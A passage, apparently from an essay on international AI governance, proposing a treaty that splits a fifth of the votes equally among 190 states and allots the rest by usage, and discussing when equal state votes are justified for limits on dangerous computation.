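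A treaty could reserve a fifth of the votes for 190 states, divided equally, and give the rest to users in proportion to their use. Each state would then have about 0.1 percent of the votes, and OpenAI's share would fall from 28.4 to 22.7 percent. One state could achieve nothing alone, but together the states could decide the outcome whenever the largest users disagreed.

Equal votes are easiest to justify for limits on how dangerous a computation may be, because the citizens of every member country would share the danger. A country that contributed nothing to a data centre has a much weaker claim to decide which scientists use it or who receives the income. The large powers could still ignore a limit they had voted against, so the treaty might have to require their agreement as well as a majority of all members.
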